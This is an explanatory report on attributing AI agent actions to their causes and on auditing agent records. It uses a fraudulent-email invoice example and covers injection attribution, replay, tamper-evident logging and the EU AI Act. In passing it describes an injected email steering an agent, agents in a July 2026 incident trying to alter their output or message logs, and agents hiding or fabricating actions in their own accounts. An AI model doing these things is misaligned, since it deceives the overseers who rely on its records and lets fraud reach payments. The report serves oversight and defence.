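Counting past incidents can't replace such experiments, because the counts depend on where the attacks were placed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks from an existing collection of agent tests and found that 84.9 percent had arrived in replies from online services, but the test designers had put the attack there in 84.6 percent of the tasks. Adjusted for the type of attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local sources, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show a difference in either direction.

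### When two emails give the same false details

Suppose email 23 comes from the same fraudster and repeats the false account. When the developer removes only email 17, the change still appears in 18 of 20 replays, because email 23 is enough to cause it. The same happens when he removes only email 23, so both emails look harmless when he tests them one at a time. The count falls to 1 in 20 only when he removes both.

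The opposite error occurs if the agent changes an account only when a second email confirms the request. Removing either email then prevents the change, so each seems to have an effect of 0.85. These effects add up to 1.70, although the two emails together raised the probability by only 0.85.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles both cases. It adds the inputs to the prompt one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the action's probability, and averages each input's credit over all possible orders. If either email is enough, email 17 gets a credit of 0.85 when it is added before email 23 and zero when it is added after, so its average is 0.425.

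| How the agent behaves | Effect of removing email 17 alone | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either email is enough | 0 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| It needs both emails | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

The Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so they are a reasonable way to divide blame. But they are the same in both rows, even though the employee has to respond differently. If either email alone is enough to cause the change, she must quarantine both, whereas if the agent needs both, removing one would have prevented it. To plan the clean-up, she should look at the results of the group removals.

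### Estimating effects from random groups

Forty emails form about 1.1 trillion possible groups, so nobody can test them all. A program can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, as *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does for the steps of a run. In a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the program gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on simulated runs like this one. It also takes a lot of computation, since 100 orders of 40 emails with 20 replays per group would require about 80,000 replays.

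ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, can need far fewer. In one example it used 32 trials to score 98 sentences. It works like this:

1. Remove a random selection of the sources, each with a 50 percent chance.
2. Ask the model how probable its original reply is with the remaining sources. The software reads this probability directly from the model, so it doesn't have to count replays.
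3. Repeat with other random selections.
4. Give each source a weight, so that adding up the weights of the sources present predicts the probability p as closely as possible.

The prediction has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₄₀v₄₀

where v is 1 for a source that is present and 0 for one that is missing, w is its weight, and b is a constant. The left-hand side converts a probability into a number without upper or lower limits, which suits a sum of weights. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises weights and pushes most of them to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sources matter for any one statement, and this is why so few trials can be enough.

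The sum is an approximation because it assumes that each source adds the same amount whatever else is present. With the two fraudulent emails, the true probability of the false change is 90 percent with either or both present and 5 percent with neither. The best-fitting weights, ignoring the penalty, predict 97 percent with both, 71 percent with one and 16 percent with neither. Both emails get the same large weight, so the method identifies the pair, which removing one email at a time did not. But it wrongly predicts that removing just one would make the false change less likely.

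ContextCite also needs the probability of a given reply, which not every commercial service reveals. It can miss a cause when it scores only part of a reply, because it keeps the earlier part fixed. If the model had already written "I will update the account to 4471" before its tool call, that sentence may keep the tool call probable even when email 17 is removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and summaries with two small models, not on agents choosing tools.

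### Labels that travel with untrusted text

Information-flow tracking uses labels instead of replays. The harness attaches a label, such as "untrusted, email 17", to any text from outside, and each step's output receives the labels of everything the step read. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a rule, for example that no account number with an untrusted label may reach the payment system. Fides and CaMeL, which Wang and colleagues class as information-flow defences, use this principle. CaMeL also splits the work between a model that plans the tool calls from the user's request and a model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

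Such labels over-report influence because the harness can't detect which inputs the model used, so it treats them all as used. Every output of the one-prompt agent, including the correct payment to supplier 3, carries 40 labels.

In return, the company gets a guarantee that replays can't provide. If the labels are complete and the rule is right, the false number can't reach the payment system, however convincing the email is. The guarantee covers only where data may go, not whether a number is false or whether an email changed the agent's decision.

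Restricting what untrusted text can affect means the agent finishes fewer tasks. A rule that no untrusted text may affect a payment would block all 40 payments, since every amount comes from an email. The company could read each email in a separate model call, so that each output carries only one email's label, and apply the rule only to new account numbers. If three of the 39 honest suppliers really have changed banks, the agent can then finish 36 of the 39 legitimate payments, and a person has to approve the other three. That seems acceptable for payments, but the restriction would block too much work for an agent whose whole job is to act on what outsiders write, such as one that answers customers' complaints.

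NeuroTaint tries to reduce the over-reporting. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it to examine a trace after the run and decide which untrusted inputs really reached a sensitive action. It looks for three kinds of influence:

- The agent copied or reworded the input. NeuroTaint compares the meaning of the two texts, so a paraphrase doesn't hide the link.
- The input changed the agent's choice of action without leaving any words in it. NeuroTaint asks whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the input had been neutral.
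- The agent stored the input in memory and used it in a later session. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the note.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. About 92 percent of the links it reported were real, and it found about 94 percent of the real links. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928 out of 1, against 0.522 for Fides. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers wrote the scenarios to cover the three kinds of influence it looks for, and because Fides is meant to restrict an agent's actions rather than explain them afterwards.

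NeuroTaint's test of whether an input influenced the agent's choices is also weaker than it may sound. It uses an average of 457 tokens per query, far too few to hold a prompt of 40 emails, so its result is probably closer to an informed opinion than to the evidence from 20 replays with and without the input. But the test adds only about a quarter of a second per step of the trace, so a company could use it to identify likely causes and then confirm them by replay.

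### Tracing a failure to a step

Developers ask which step went wrong more often than which input was responsible. The agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out, so that step is rarely the one that went wrong. Shah's method repeats each step with the same prompt and lets the run continue from there. An early, irrelevant step can seem important because repeating it also repeats the decisive step that comes later. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose repetition still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

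Repeating a model's decision helps find errors caused by chance, but it works less well when an input deceived the model. If email 17 deceives the model in 18 of 20 replays, repeating the decision with the email still in the prompt will rarely change the outcome, so no step looks responsible. To identify the email as the cause, the developer has to repeat the decision without it.

Most research has tested whether a model can identify the faulty step by reading the trace alone. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying these errors by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems, and each was unsure about 15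 to 30 percent of their answers. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

Those figures are now out of date. Later in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*AgenTracer*) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures. They labelled the failures by correcting steps in a failed run until the run succeeded, or by inserting errors into successful runs. The table shows how often three models named the right step in Who&When without being given the correct answer to the agents' task.

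| Model | Hand-built agent system | Automatically generated systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% | 37.3% |

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the trace to a language model and looks for the faulty step in the model's internal activity instead of asking the model to name it. The paper reports the best results of any method it compared on four benchmarks. On the two parts of Who&When, ReCast beat the strongest alternative by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points.

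Some benchmarks accidentally reveal the answer, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better diagnosis. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, and it was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels put the error at the point where they stopped. When Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 had a step that made success impossible, and on those the rule did hardly better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem in part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Inserting an error there also removed the agent's reasoning from all later steps, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7 percent of the time.

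The labels also give each failure only one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead offers 289 cases in which experts could give several valid answers. Canale and Soulis use no labels. In their benchmark, a model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the agent's own action.

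They tested 13 recent models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with an interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between the models was statistically reliable, and no model could repair 5 of the failures. These results can't be compared directly with the accuracies on Who&When, because this task accepts any repair that works, even if the original mistake was somewhere else, and is easier in that respect. The agents also repeated all 62 failures consistently, whereas a company may have to investigate a failure that happened only once.

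A single diagnosis may be unreliable, even from a good model. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74 percent of them. A model that diagnoses failures well also may not be as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it studied finished failures, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs unfold and could replace one action. A company choosing a model to monitor its agents should therefore test it on live runs.

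### Asking the model why it acted

The employee could ask the agent why it changed the account, and it might reply that company policy requires up-to-date supplier records. The model generates that reply from the conversation in its prompt, as it does any other text. It has no log of the computation behind its earlier tool call, so the reply can't establish what caused the change. The explanation may be right, but it may also be plausible and wrong, and email 17 may have supplied it.

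Reasoning the model wrote before the tool call is somewhat better evidence, because it was in the model's context when the model chose the action. But both this reasoning and the sources a model cites can leave out what mattered.

A model may also be a poor judge of its own mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues showed models the same wrong claim either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from elsewhere. An agent that rereads its own decision to trust email 17 may therefore defend it. Giving the trace to a separate model avoids that bias, but its answer is still an opinion based on reading the trace.

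The agent's explanation can help the developer choose what to test. The developer can remove the policy the agent mentioned and replay the decision. If the false change still appears in 18 of 20 replays, the policy didn't make the difference. If the agent instead points to email 17, the developer needs 40 replays instead of 820.

### When replay gives the wrong answer

A replay is informative only if it recreates the conditions of the original decision. The model is often the first thing to change. Suppose the provider has withdrawn the version that the agent used, and its replacement makes the false change in 2 of 20 replays with email 17 and in 1 of 20 without it. The measured effect of 0.05 shows that the email has little influence on the new model, but doesn't show how the old model responded to it. The developer should always report how often the unchanged replays, which include email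 17, reproduce the original action. If they rarely do, the experiment can't rule out the email as the cause.

Even the same version of a model can give different replies to the same input. Shah notes that commercial services may do this at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because a computation can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A model running alone on the developer's own machine, with a fixed starting point for its random numbers, reproduced its earlier output exactly.

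The tools can differ in less obvious ways. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and compared the continuations with the original runs. Each restored copy had the same fingerprint as the saved state, and all the copies of a state behaved alike. Yet they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original run. The experiment shows that comparing replays only with one another can miss an error that comparing them with the original run would reveal. It used a fixed script instead of a model, and the final result was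 the same in every case, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change an agent's decision.

Exact replay isn't always possible. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded runs on software-repair tasks replayed exactly. The other 24 produced values that differed each time, such as random tokens, and the first mismatch typically came at step 17.

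A replay can mislead the developer even when the model and tools work perfectly, because an input may have changed data outside the agent's history. Email 17 led to the payment by putting a false account in the supplier record. If the developer removes the email from the history and replays only the payment step, the agent still reads the false account and pays the fraudster, so the email appears to have had no effect. To measure its full effect, he has to restore the record to its state before the email arrived and replay everything from there without the email.

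Changing an input can also make the agent take a step it didn't take in the original run. Without email 17, for example, it might look up supplier 17's website. The harness has no saved result for that lookup, and the live website may have changed since. The developer has to simulate a reply, which can affect the outcome. A company that expects to need this evidence should run its replays within days of an incident, while the original model is still available and people remember what state the other systems were in.

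## How can an auditor trust the record?

Tracing the false account to email 17 and replaying the agent's decision both rely on a record that the company's own software wrote. Suppose the company claims the lost payment from its insurer, and the insurer sends an auditor. She has to establish four things:

- Nobody has altered the entries since the harness wrote them.
- No action is missing.
- Each entry identifies who acted, and on whose authority.
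- She can check all of this without taking the company's word for it.

A record can pass one of these tests and fail another. An unaltered log can still be missing a payment, and a complete log can list every payment under a login that ten agents share.

### Linking entries so that edits show

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The table shows three entries from the invoice run. The fingerprints are invented and have only four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

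| Entry | Contents | Previous entry's fingerprint, stored in this entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:36:40, reader sends message 96 with account 4471 | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 10:38:05, updater changes supplier 17's account to 4471 | 5c1e | b907 |
| 3 | 10:42:00, payer sends a payment to account 4471 | b907 | 2d6a |

Suppose a manager wants to blame a clerk for the fraud and changes "updater" to "clerk" in entry 2. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 71f3, but entry 3 still contains b907. When the auditor recalculates the fingerprints, she finds the mismatch.

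The manager can remove the mismatch by writing 71f3 into entry 3. This changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 2d6a to 8e40, but no later entry contains the old value, so the log passes the check again. In a longer log he would also have to rewrite every later entry, which a program can do quickly. The logging library described in *AuditWeave* (2026) records about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core, and at that speed rewriting a million entries would take about 22 seconds.

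Even a careless forger can change the last entry without being detected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a chained log of 10,000 artificial entries in ten places. The chain revealed nine of the edits but not the one to the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against.

### Keeping a fingerprint out of the company's reach

The manager's forgery fails if someone outside the company already holds the fingerprint 2d6a. The latest fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so checking the log against that one short code would expose a change to any of them. The company could send the latest fingerprint to the insurer every hour or store it with a timestamping service. It could still forge entries written after the last fingerprint it shared.

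To check entry 2 against that fingerprint, the auditor would need every entry from there to the end of the log. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The harness combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, remains. For four entries with fingerprints f₁ to f₄,

root = h(h(f₁, f₂), h(f₃, f₄))

where h is the hash function. The company publishes the root. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, it gives the auditor entry 2, f₁ and h(f₃, f₄). She calculates f₂ herself, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the published root. She never sees the other entries. For a log of a million entries she would need only about 20 fingerprints. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

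Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root for every 100 entries on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain. Each root incorporates the one before it, so an auditor can tell if a batch is missing. They estimate this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network, against $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At 12 actions a minute, the invoice agent would take more than eight minutes to fill a batch, and the company could rewrite those entries until it published the root.

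A published root also exposes a company that keeps two versions of its log, one for the insurer and one for the bank. Each version passes its own checks, so neither the chain nor the tree detected this in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, but the published roots did every time. The blockchain is useful mainly when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust. If the company and its insurer can agree on a timestamping service, that may be cheaper.

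Another approach is to sign the entries inside attested hardware. A protected part of the processor runs the recording program and stores the signing key, which the company can't read. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement identifying the running program, which the auditor compares with a published version. If that program numbers each entry and only adds new ones, the manager can't obtain a valid signature for a second version of entry 2. *Right to History* (2026) reports that one such append-only memory added about 4 percent overhead, though in a distributed computing system rather than an agent's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation to future work and point out that a stolen key would defeat it.

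Few agent systems had any of this protection when Wang and colleagues surveyed them. The researchers warn that their collection is not exhaustive, but none of the descriptions in it established that a trace was tamper-evident or attested. Whoever ran the agent could therefore have edited, shortened or reordered the trace. That is acceptable for debugging, where the same people write and read the trace, but not for an audit.

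Other systems described in 2026 do offer tamper-evident records. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a whole agent session and adds a trusted timestamp. The full system from Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing each batch for publication took about 30 milliseconds but can run in the background. The developers made these measurements themselves, mostly on artificial workloads. Still, a model call takes so much longer that speed is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

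### Actions that never entered the log

If the harness never records a payment, the hash chain has no gap, because the next entry contains the fingerprint of the last entry the harness wrote.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. A harness can also leave things out without sabotage, as SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, did. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls that the model had requested, because SWE-agent rejected the replies containing them and saved neither the replies nor its rejections.

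Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor who reads only the payer's own log cannot tell whether every payment had approval. Suppose the payer makes two approved payments and logs both. If it also makes a third, unapproved payment and leaves it out, the log is identical. A signature on the log doesn't help, because it is equally valid in both cases.

The auditor therefore needs a second record of the run from a source that the agent and its harness can't change. Agents in the July 2026 incident tried to alter their outputs or message logs, though OpenAI says this didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

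### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a design called the Agent Execution Record. The agent writes one account of the run, recording for each step what it intended, which tools it called, what it observed and what it concluded. Three interceptors record what really happened:

- A relay in front of each tool server saves every request and reply.
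- A hook in the command line saves every command before it runs.
- A background program watches the agent's folders for new, changed and deleted files.

The agent can read the interceptors' logs but can't change them. After the run, a program called the reconciler compares these logs with the agent's own account of what it did. A tool call that appears only in the logs is a hidden action, and one that appears only in the agent's account is a fabricated action. The reconciler also compares the inputs, so it would catch an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

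The reconciler summarises the result as a fidelity score between 0 and 1. An auditor should also read the list of mismatches, because a high score can hide a serious omission. If the payer made 200 tool calls and did not report one payment, 99.5 percent of the calls would still match.

Vispute and Kadam deployed their design on a preliminary basis with an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems, but they report no fidelity scores. Their paper describes a planned evaluation, so there is no evidence yet of how many hidden or fabricated actions the design would find. The design also can't check everything. If the agent runs a script that contacts the bank directly, the command log shows that the script started but probably not what it sent. The interceptors can confirm what the agent did, but not the reasons it gave.

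Dai and colleagues tested a comparison of this kind. They kept a ledger of all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed, and stored it where the harness couldn't write to it. They then altered one item in each of many harness records and compared the records with the ledger. The table shows the results beside those of people and models given only the records. The readers and the ledger comparison were tested on different records, but with the same kinds of alteration.

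| Who or what checked | Altered records caught | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Dai and colleagues had finalized the comparison rules before these last runs. On an earlier set, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the team added exceptions to the rules. They then gave a model the rules and asked it to insert false statements that would pass. The model failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line change to the rules, all 50 further attempts failed.

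The ledger can also be false if the harness gives the model the same false result that it records. In one experiment, the harness changed failed software test results to passes before the model saw them. The traffic log contained the false results, but the process log had captured the real ones and revealed all 11 changes. All of this involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is only indirect evidence about payments.

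These ledgers are not yet standard. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. For payments, though, the invoice company already has a second record, its bank statement. The auditor can compare the statement with the log and look for payments that appear in only one of them. To confirm that a person approved every payment, she would have to match each payment on the statement with an approval, and a single unapproved payment would disprove the claim.

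### On whose authority did the payer act?

A bank statement shows that money left the account, but not which agent sent it. Zhao describes a similar case in which a mail server delivered four messages from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log listed three. Other people could have used the account, so an auditor couldn't tell who had sent the fourth. Each subagent therefore needs its own login or signing key. NovaFabric ties the signing identity to the particular running program.

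The record must also show where each subagent's permission came from. For the payer, it could contain two grants:

| Granted by | Granted to | Permission | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance manager | Main agent | Update supplier records and pay invoices up to $5,000 | All of this month |
| Main agent | Payer | Pay invoices up to $5,000 | 10:30 to 11:30 today |

The auditor starts from the payment and works backwards. At each step she checks that the signature is genuine, that the permission was valid at 10:42, and that nobody passed on more authority than they had. If the main agent had authorised the payer to spend $10,000, the second grant would be invalid.

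Bindschaedler and colleagues use a delegation field that holds the requesting agent's identity, the scope of the permission, and the fingerprint of the log entry for the request. The fingerprint lets an auditor follow a delegation from one company's log into another's. In a simulated incident, a search of this field found the one relevant delegation, while a keyword search of an ordinary log returned 13 candidates. The Agent Execution Record also includes a chain of authority, for instance from an automatic trigger to a team and then to an agent with read-only access.

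In the invoice example, the chain leads to the finance manager, although the fraudster supplied the account number. The record should therefore show whose permission an agent used separately from what information led it to act.

If an employee clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the approval is recorded in a log that the agent itself can write. Zhao contrasts this with a grant from a separate authorisation server, which an auditor can verify. For a payment, the grant should name the supplier, account and amount. One grant can cover a batch of payments, so the employee doesn't have to approve each one separately. The record still can't show whether she understood what she was approving.

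### Deleting data without breaking the chain

A record detailed enough to trace email 17 also contains suppliers' bank details, employees' names and confidential prices. Many privacy laws give people the right to have their personal data deleted, but if an entry is removed from a hash chain, an auditor can't tell the deletion from tampering.

To allow erasure without breaking the chain, the harness encrypts the contents and stores them separately, and the chain holds only their fingerprint. The company can then erase the contents by destroying the key, which also makes every backup copy unreadable. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted contents after a set period and adds a new entry to record the erasure. It keeps the original entry, so the chain still passes its check.

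The company has to plan its keys with erasure in mind. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret. A company can then give an auditor the keys to only three entries out of a thousand, which protects the trade secrets in the rest. But destroying one entry's key erases nothing, because anyone with the batch key or the master secret can calculate it again. The invoice company would do better to create a separate random key for each supplier, so that it could erase one supplier's data by destroying that key and keep the rest.

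Someone could work out short contents, such as an account number, from their fingerprint by calculating the fingerprint of every possible value and looking for a match. The harness can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the contents before calculating the fingerprint, and erasing that number when it erases the key.

After erasure, the auditor could still confirm that the updater acted at 10:38:05, but a developer could no longer replay its decision. Wang and colleagues note that the material a company removes for privacy may be exactly what a verifier needs. A sensible compromise is to erase the record's contents much earlier than its structure, subject to any legal minimum, and to suspend erasure for runs under investigation. It is less clear whether destroying a key satisfies deletion laws. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this depends partly on the jurisdiction and on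 whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

Erasing contents early also saves most of the storage. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute all year produces 6.3 million entries, which occupy about 3.2 GB at 512 bytes each. Storing a separate 80 KB prompt for every action would take about 500 GB.

### Testing the record with planted actions

An auditor can measure how much of a run she could trace by planting actions whose causes she already knows. Zhao proposes a test of this kind but has not run it. For the invoice agent, it could work as follows:

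1. The auditor sets up the system as for a stop drill, with a simulated bank and a script in place of the model. The script takes 60 actions, each in response to an input that she has chosen.
2. The harness records the run as usual.
3. A colleague who hasn't seen her list receives the record and the simulated bank's log. For each action he names the input behind it, or reports that the evidence doesn't settle the question.
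4. The auditor compares his answers with her list.

The planted actions should cover the places where links tend to break.

| Planted action | Number | Likely cause of a poor result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays an account number copied from one email | 20 | The harness doesn't save the exact prompt or tool arguments |
| Skips a check because an email asked it to | 10 | Each prompt contains too many emails |
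| Uses a message from another subagent | 10 | The harness doesn't record messages between subagents |
| Uses a note saved by an earlier run | 10 | The note has lost its source |
| Sends a payment without going through the harness | 10 | The record has no entry, so only the bank's log shows the payment |

Suppose the colleague traces 48 actions correctly, leaves 9 undecided and gets 3 wrong. The company can then trace 80 percent of such actions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 68 to 88 percent. The three wrong answers are more worrying than the nine undecided ones, because they could lead the company to quarantine a harmless email and leave the fraudulent one in use. The auditor should also report each kind of action separately, since the colleague could trace 80 percent overall without tracing any of the ten actions based on old notes.

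She should then damage copies of the record and repeat the exercise. She might delete an entry, remove an approver's name, or cut off the end of the log and sign the shortened version. The colleague should detect the tampering or leave more actions undecided. If he still answers confidently about actions whose evidence is gone, he is guessing.

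## What do laws and standards require?

The insurer's auditor can examine only the records that the company chose to keep. A regulator investigating a stock-trading algorithm is in a better position, because the law requires trading firms to be able to stop their algorithms and to record where each order came from. The EU will require something similar of some AI systems from December 2027. In the United States, a general duty to be able to stop AI systems has only been proposed.

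### Automated trading

In the EU, Article 12 of a regulation known as RTS 6 has since 2018 required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets they are connected to. The same article requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm with one faulty algorithm would have to cancel all its orders.

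Under an equivalent rule for payments, the employee in the invoice example could cancel both queued payments at once and see that the payer had placed them, but she wouldn't have a record tracing them back to email 17.

RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a policy on when to use the kill switch. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does at all times. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and needs a plan for the orders and positions that remain. It must test these arrangements every year and assess its own compliance. If the firm can't cancel its orders for technical reasons, the exchange must be able to do it.

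The 2010 US rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to have checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. It doesn't mention a kill switch. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight Capital broke this rule with a limit that didn't block any orders. RTS 6 requires similar limits, so an EU firm needs both automatic limits and a kill switch for whatever the limits miss.

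Trading rules also specify what records firms must keep. Under Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in 2012, US brokers and exchanges report each order's origin, routing, changes, cancellation and execution to a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Identifiers link these events, so a regulator can follow one order through several firms. In the EU, an order record includes codes for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the order. High-frequency traders must keep their order records for five years.

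Events from different firms can be put in order only if the firms' clocks agree. The EU allows high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from official time by at most 100 microseconds. The US generally allows brokers 50 milliseconds, and Knight's router made about 75 trades in that time. An invoice agent that acts every five seconds doesn't need such accurate clocks. It needs the linking identifiers much more, because without them the bank and the company have no common name for a payment.

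None of these records shows which market data led an algorithm to place an order. That gap matters less for an ordinary trading algorithm, because an investigator can usually run it again on saved data and get the same order. A language model may respond differently each time, so if rules for agents copied the trading rules word for word, they would omit the record investigators most need, which is the information that led the agent to act.

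### The stop duty in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as machinery.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

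The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a maximum time to stop. Perez adds that the Act leaves open how to handle a system that resists and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A provider could argue that a button that ends the main agent's loop is enough. The best reply is that the Act requires a safe state, and a system with two fraudulent payments still in a queue hasn't reached one.

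Proof of compliance depends heavily on the provider. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system before selling it and keeps technical documentation for the authorities. If an authority later finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be short but can't exceed 15 working days, or about three weeks. An agent taking 12 actions a minute, day and night, would take more than 360,000 actions in that time, so this power can't replace a stop that the deployer controls.

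These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The invoice agent probably won't have to comply at either date, because paying suppliers is not on the list. If the same company used the same model to rank job applicants, Articles 12 and 14 would apply. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so access to a bank account doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

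### Must the log show which input caused an action?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for an agent with memory, because a note it saves in January can lead to a payment in September.

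Suppose that the invoice agent did fall under the Act, and its log contained only "10:38:05, updater changed supplier 17's account". A provider could argue that this is enough, because it records an event and its time, and Article 12 doesn't mention causes. The article requires input data only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces with a database. These must log the input that led to a match. If legislators had wanted this from every system, they could have written it into the general rule.

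A regulator could reply that the logs are meant to provide a level of traceability appropriate to the system's use. A deceptive email is among the most obvious risks for an agent that reads email from strangers, and a log with no record of the emails can't help anyone identify it.

The provider's reading fits the wording of Article 12 better, although the regulator's has a reasonable basis in the article's purpose. Even on the regulator's reading, the log would have to show only which inputs were present. Article 12 does not require a provider to establish by replay which of the 40 emails changed the outcome.

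The Act does mention causes in Article 73, which covers serious incidents such as a death or serious damage to property. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the harm, in most cases within 15 days of learning of the incident. To establish this link, the provider need not identify the particular input that led to the harm. But it must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting a false note from an agent's memory could be such an alteration, so the provider should save a copy first.

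### What the standards add

Authorities presume that a provider meets a duty in the EU AI Act if it follows a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised for that duty. The main candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, which had become a draft international standard by 2025. It covers how AI systems log events and what information the entries contain. A common format would make logs from different providers easier to compare, but the order of events still wouldn't show which events depended on others.

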